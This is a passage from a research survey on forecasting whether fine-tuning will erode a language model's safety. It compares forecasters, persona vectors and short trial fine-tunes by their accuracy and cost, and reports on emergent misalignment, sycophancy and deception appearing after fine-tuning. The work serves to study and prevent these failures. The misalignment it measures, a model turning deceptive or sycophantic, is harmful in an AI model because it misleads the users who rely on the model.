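The method correctly forecast a rise in all four cases, and it ordered the two instruction sets and the two code sets correctly within each pair. But it ranked both instruction sets above both code sets, when the code sets did more damage. Spearman's rank correlation across all four is −0.6. The average error is 4.0 percentage points, barely better than the 4.2 from forecasting no change.

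Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so these were not blind forecasts either. For the instructions without safety topics, the forecast is 46.9% at α = 1, 52.1% at α = 2 and 1.1% at α = 3, where the model's output breaks down. A user who had not yet fine-tuned the model would not know which forecast to believe.

The method had mixed success with data that secretly taught a preference. It forecast that the model would name the panda as its favorite animal 25.8% of the time, close to the actual 30.0%. For Ronald Reagan as favorite leader, it forecast 22.0%, far below the actual 98.4%. For New York City, it forecast a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but fine-tuning cut the rate to 3.4%.

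Persona vectors, introduced by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in 2025, offer a more targeted version of this idea. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. The projection difference of a dataset is how much further its answers lie along that direction, on average, than the model's own answers to the same prompts. A large difference suggests that training will strengthen the trait. The projection difference has the same form as the exact *DataShield* score averaged over a dataset, and computing it requires only the starting model. Using it to forecast safety erosion would require a direction for compliance with harmful requests.

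### Forecasting by reading the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts on a much harder benchmark. It has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure.

The forecaster is a logistic regression with four inputs. The first two are how often the failure appeared after earlier fine-tunes and how often the target model already shows it. The other two come from language models that inspect the data and rate how strongly it pushes toward each failure. These inputs are the rating for the failure being forecast and the highest rating for any failure. The forecaster doesn't need the target model's weights, so it also works for closed models.

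The researchers built the forecaster with 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets. Its AUC was 0.801, compared with 0.653 for the best frontier language model asked directly for a forecast. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting the 22% average. On a version of the test with equal numbers of rises and non-rises, it was right 69.7% of the time, which is well above chance but not accurate enough to replace testing.

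The benchmark does not measure ordinary safety erosion. It counts a failure only if it increases by more than the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning, which removes much of the effect that harmless data has. The tests are multiple-choice questions rather than harmful requests, and many of the datasets contain deliberate examples of misbehavior. A language model can recognize bad advice by reading it, but the math problems in GSM8K contain little that it could flag as objectionable.

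Separate forecasts for each type of failure are still useful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tunes with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can produce different kinds of misalignment.

Among these forecasts, only the one by Chen, Lee and colleagues was tested on models and datasets that were both new to it. Jin and Ren tested theirs on new tasks but built a separate forecaster for each model. Su and Zhang's cautious limit held in all 43 new conditions of their confirmatory studies, though each condition needed its own reference run. Filters have also transferred to new models. When *DataShield* filtered Alpaca for Phi-3-medium, a model not used to build the filter, the ASR on one test was 17.1% instead of 76.0%. But even a filter that works on a new model doesn't predict what the ASR will be.

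### The alternative: a short trial

A company could instead fine-tune the model briefly on a sample of the data and then send it harmful requests. This often takes no more computation than a forecast. On one processor, Wang, Xu and colleagues took 28 to 42 minutes to fine-tune Qwen3-14B with LoRA and about 7.5 minutes to make their forecast. Training on a tenth of the data should take about 3 to 4 minutes, plus the time to test the model. Gradient scores take more computation than such a trial, but they also show which examples to remove.

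When a precise guarantee is needed, training can even take less computation than forecasting. If a model keeps a fact in 59 separate runs, the chance of forgetting it is below 5% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. Su and Zhang's measurements took as much computation as 38 runs when training lasted 40 steps, and 68 runs when it lasted 80. The forecaster that reads the data needs little computation for each new dataset, but its benchmark required more than 300 fine-tunes because each fine-tune provides answers to at most 16 questions.

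A trial needs a reasonably large test. If fine-tuning raises the ASR from 5% to 10%, the difference is about three standard errors with 500 test requests before and after, but only 1.3 with 100. The choice of requests matters too, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that two benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether the same fine-tune had made a model safer. Measuring how far the trial shifts the model's output probabilities is not a good substitute for testing its responses. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a larger shift went with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, although each correlation came from only six fine-tunes.

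The main weakness of a short trial is that it can end before the damage begins. In the SQSD experiments, most of Qwen3-8B's safety loss on Dolly came late in the run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models mastered their new task before emergent misalignment appeared, so in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. For the same reason, a clean result from a short trial is weak evidence that a longer run will be safe. A short trial can also overstate the lasting damage, since some LoRA runs are least safe after an epoch or two and then recover.

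Running the trial on a smaller model saves money but adds another source of error. In the same study, only 2 of 12 open models showed consistent emergent misalignment, and it was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Hawkins and colleagues found that larger and smaller models in the same family often reacted differently to the same data. Chen, Lee and colleagues had language models make forecasts using the results of weaker models trained on the same dataset. These forecasts were less accurate than those of their own system, which didn't have the weaker models' results.

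They also argue that a forecast avoids creating a misaligned model, which matters most when AI systems run fine-tuning experiments without supervision. This is a smaller concern for a company testing a customer's harmless file in isolation. A forecast would save the most work when there are too many combinations to try. Ten datasets can form 720 different sequences of three, and the results from Mistral and Llama show that the order can matter as much as the data. None of these methods has been tested on forecasting the safety of such sequences.
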